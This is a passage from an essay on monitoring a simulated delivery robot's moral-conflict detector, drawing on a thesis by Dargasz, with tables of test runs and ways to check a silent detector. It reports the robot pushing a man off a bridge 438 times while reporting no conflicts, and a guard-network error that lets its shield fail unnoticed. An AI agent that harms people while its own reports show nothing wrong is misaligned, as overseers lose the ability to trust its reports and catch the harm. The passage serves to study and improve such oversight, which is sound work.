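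She then moved the man to the right bridge without retraining anything. The guard network didn't assign a high risk to stepping onto the right bridge, so the robot crossed it as before and pushed him in. Over 1,000 episodes, it made 1,000 deliveries, pushed someone 438 times and reported no conflicts. (One sentence of the thesis places the original training in the world with the man on the right bridge, evidently by mistake, since the move would then have changed nothing.)

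The robot was right to report no conflicts. Nobody in this world falls into the water by accident, so until the robot pushed the man, its only moral duty was not to push him. After a push there was someone to rescue, but nobody was left on the bridge to push. Even if the delivery counted as an obligation, the robot could have made it without pushing anyone by using the empty left bridge. The robot breached the same duty in all 438 pushes and failed to recognise that it had.

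The robot's 438 pushes in 1,000 episodes probably understate how often it pushed the man when it had to cross a bridge. When Dargasz retrained only the guard network, the robot stopped pushing people but made only 586 deliveries, because its delivery policy still headed for the right bridge. It got lost when it started on the northern shore, from which it had to cross. If it failed only in episodes where it had to cross, there were 414 of these, close to the number of pushes in the earlier run. The robot may therefore have pushed the man nearly every time it needed a bridge.

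#### The same zero in five runs

Dargasz reports no conflicts in four other runs of 1,000 episodes. In two of them, she had moved the dangerous spot where people fall in.

| Run | Deliveries | Pushes | Rescues | Conflicts reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man moved, nothing retrained | 1,000 | 438 | not reported | 0 |
| Man moved, guard network retrained | 586 | 0 | not reported | 0 |
| Man moved, guard network and delivery policy retrained | 1,000 | 0 | not reported | 0 |
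| Dangerous spot moved, nothing retrained | 1,000 | 0 | 99 | 0 |
| Dangerous spot moved, rescue network retrained | 1,000 | 0 | 417 | 0 |

In each of the last two runs, someone was in the water in 396 episodes. Some episodes must have included more than one rescue. A supervisor who saw only the last column couldn't tell the robot that pushed 438 people from the one that left most people in the water, or tell either of them from the robots that did well.

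Comparing breaches with reported conflicts reveals much more. In three of Dargasz's other tests, the robot pushed 44, 17 and 40 people and reported the same number of conflicts each time, as one would expect if it pushed people only when a higher duty seemed to require it. In the run with 438 pushes and no conflicts, no higher duty could explain any of the pushes. Designers can look for such unexplained breaches in any agent, as long as they count breaches independently of the agent's own judgement, as the simulation did here by registering every push.

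Inspecting the robot's reasoning would not have been enough. Dargasz prefers to judge her agent mainly by its reasons and uses its rewards for diagnosis. In this run, a display of its reasoning could have shown the correct rule, "don't push", and a shield that appeared to enforce it. Only the count of pushes showed that the shield wasn't working.

#### One error in two components

The run also reveals a design weakness that would cause missed conflicts. The detector and the shield both use the guard network's list of safe moves. Suppose a woman is drowning beyond the right bridge, and the route over the left bridge would take too long. The rescue network chooses the step onto the right bridge, which the guard network wrongly lists as safe. The step then appears to meet both duties, so the test finds no conflict and the shield lets the robot take it.

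Here the robot would miss a real conflict, and its count would still be zero. If it had noticed the conflict, its priority for rescue might have led to the same push, but it would first have reported the conflict, which people could then examine. A sensor that measures the distance to anyone ahead could expose the error, because it doesn't depend on what the guard network has learned.

### Judging a silent detector

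A detector may report nothing for several reasons, and only one of them is good news. Each requires a different check:

| Reason for silence | Example | Check that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| There is no conflict | the nurse arrives at 8:08 | find a plan that meets every duty, and test it in a second model or in practice |
| A duty is missing | the robot's only duty is to people who may drown, and someone is stuck in the water but safe | have people who haven't seen the robot's list write down the duties in the same case, then compare |
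| A fact is missing | the message about the nurse's delay never reached the robot | compare the robot's facts with an independent record, and rerun the detector with the full facts |
| The model is wrong | the guard network counts a push as safe | compare its predictions with what happened, and look for unexplained breaches |
| The criterion is too lax | medicine due at 8:10 counts as on time if it arrives "this morning" | rerun the detector with every standard that the responsible people would defend |
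| The representation can't show conflicts | a single total combines the scores for medicine and sleep | give it two cases that differ only in whether there is a conflict, and see whether it represents them differently |

If a detector stopped searching before it had an answer, it should say so, and nobody should count this as silence.

It makes sense for designers to check the representation first, because if the detector can't represent a conflict, correcting its facts won't make it report one. They can often do this check on paper. They can then plant a conflict to test the detector. In the world with two bridges, they could put the man on the right bridge and a drowning woman beyond him, and make the detour too long. If the detector reports nothing, they know something is wrong before the robot has pushed anyone.

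Designers should plant the test conflict in the environment where the robot will work. Dargasz's guard network would have passed a test with the man on the left bridge, where it had trained. Designers should repeat the test after any change that affects where people stand, what the sensors can detect or how long a task takes.

Designers can't find a missing duty by planting a conflict, because they will build the test from duties they have already thought of. To find the duties they missed, they need other people, such as patients, nurses and relatives who complain. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* allows a committee to act as moral advisor, which could help because its members may think of other duties. But a committee that sees only the robot's reports will probably miss the same duties as the robot.

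A robot can miss a conflict for several reasons at once. Suppose it doesn't know that the nurse will be late and also counts any delivery before noon as punctual. Correcting only the arrival time won't make it detect the conflict, because the deadline is still too loose, and correcting only the deadline won't either, because the robot still expects the nurse at 8:08. Designers who undo each correction before trying the next will conclude that neither setting was the problem. A better method starts with a planted conflict in which all the duties, facts and standards are known to be right, then restores the robot's own versions one at a time until it stops reporting the conflict.

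To show that there was really no conflict, designers need a plan that would have met all the robot's duties. Every other row of the table describes a fault, and failing to find a fault doesn't prove that such a plan existed. For the nurse who arrives at 8:08, the plan is to leave at 8:08 and deliver at 8:09. Designers can have the detector store a plan whenever it reports no conflict, and have someone check a random sample. This check relies on the list of duties and the standards for meeting them being right, so it doesn't replace the other checks.

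A long period without alarms can be a sign that a conflict detector is failing. Suppose that in tests a detector raised a false alarm in 5% of the cases without a conflict. If it still works the same way, it should raise about five false alarms in 100 similar cases that contain no conflicts. The chance that it raises none is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, if the cases are independent. A hospital that gets no alarms in 100 cases therefore shouldn't assume that there were no conflicts. Probably either the cases differ from those in the tests or the detector has stopped working, and the hospital can find out which by running some of the original test cases again.
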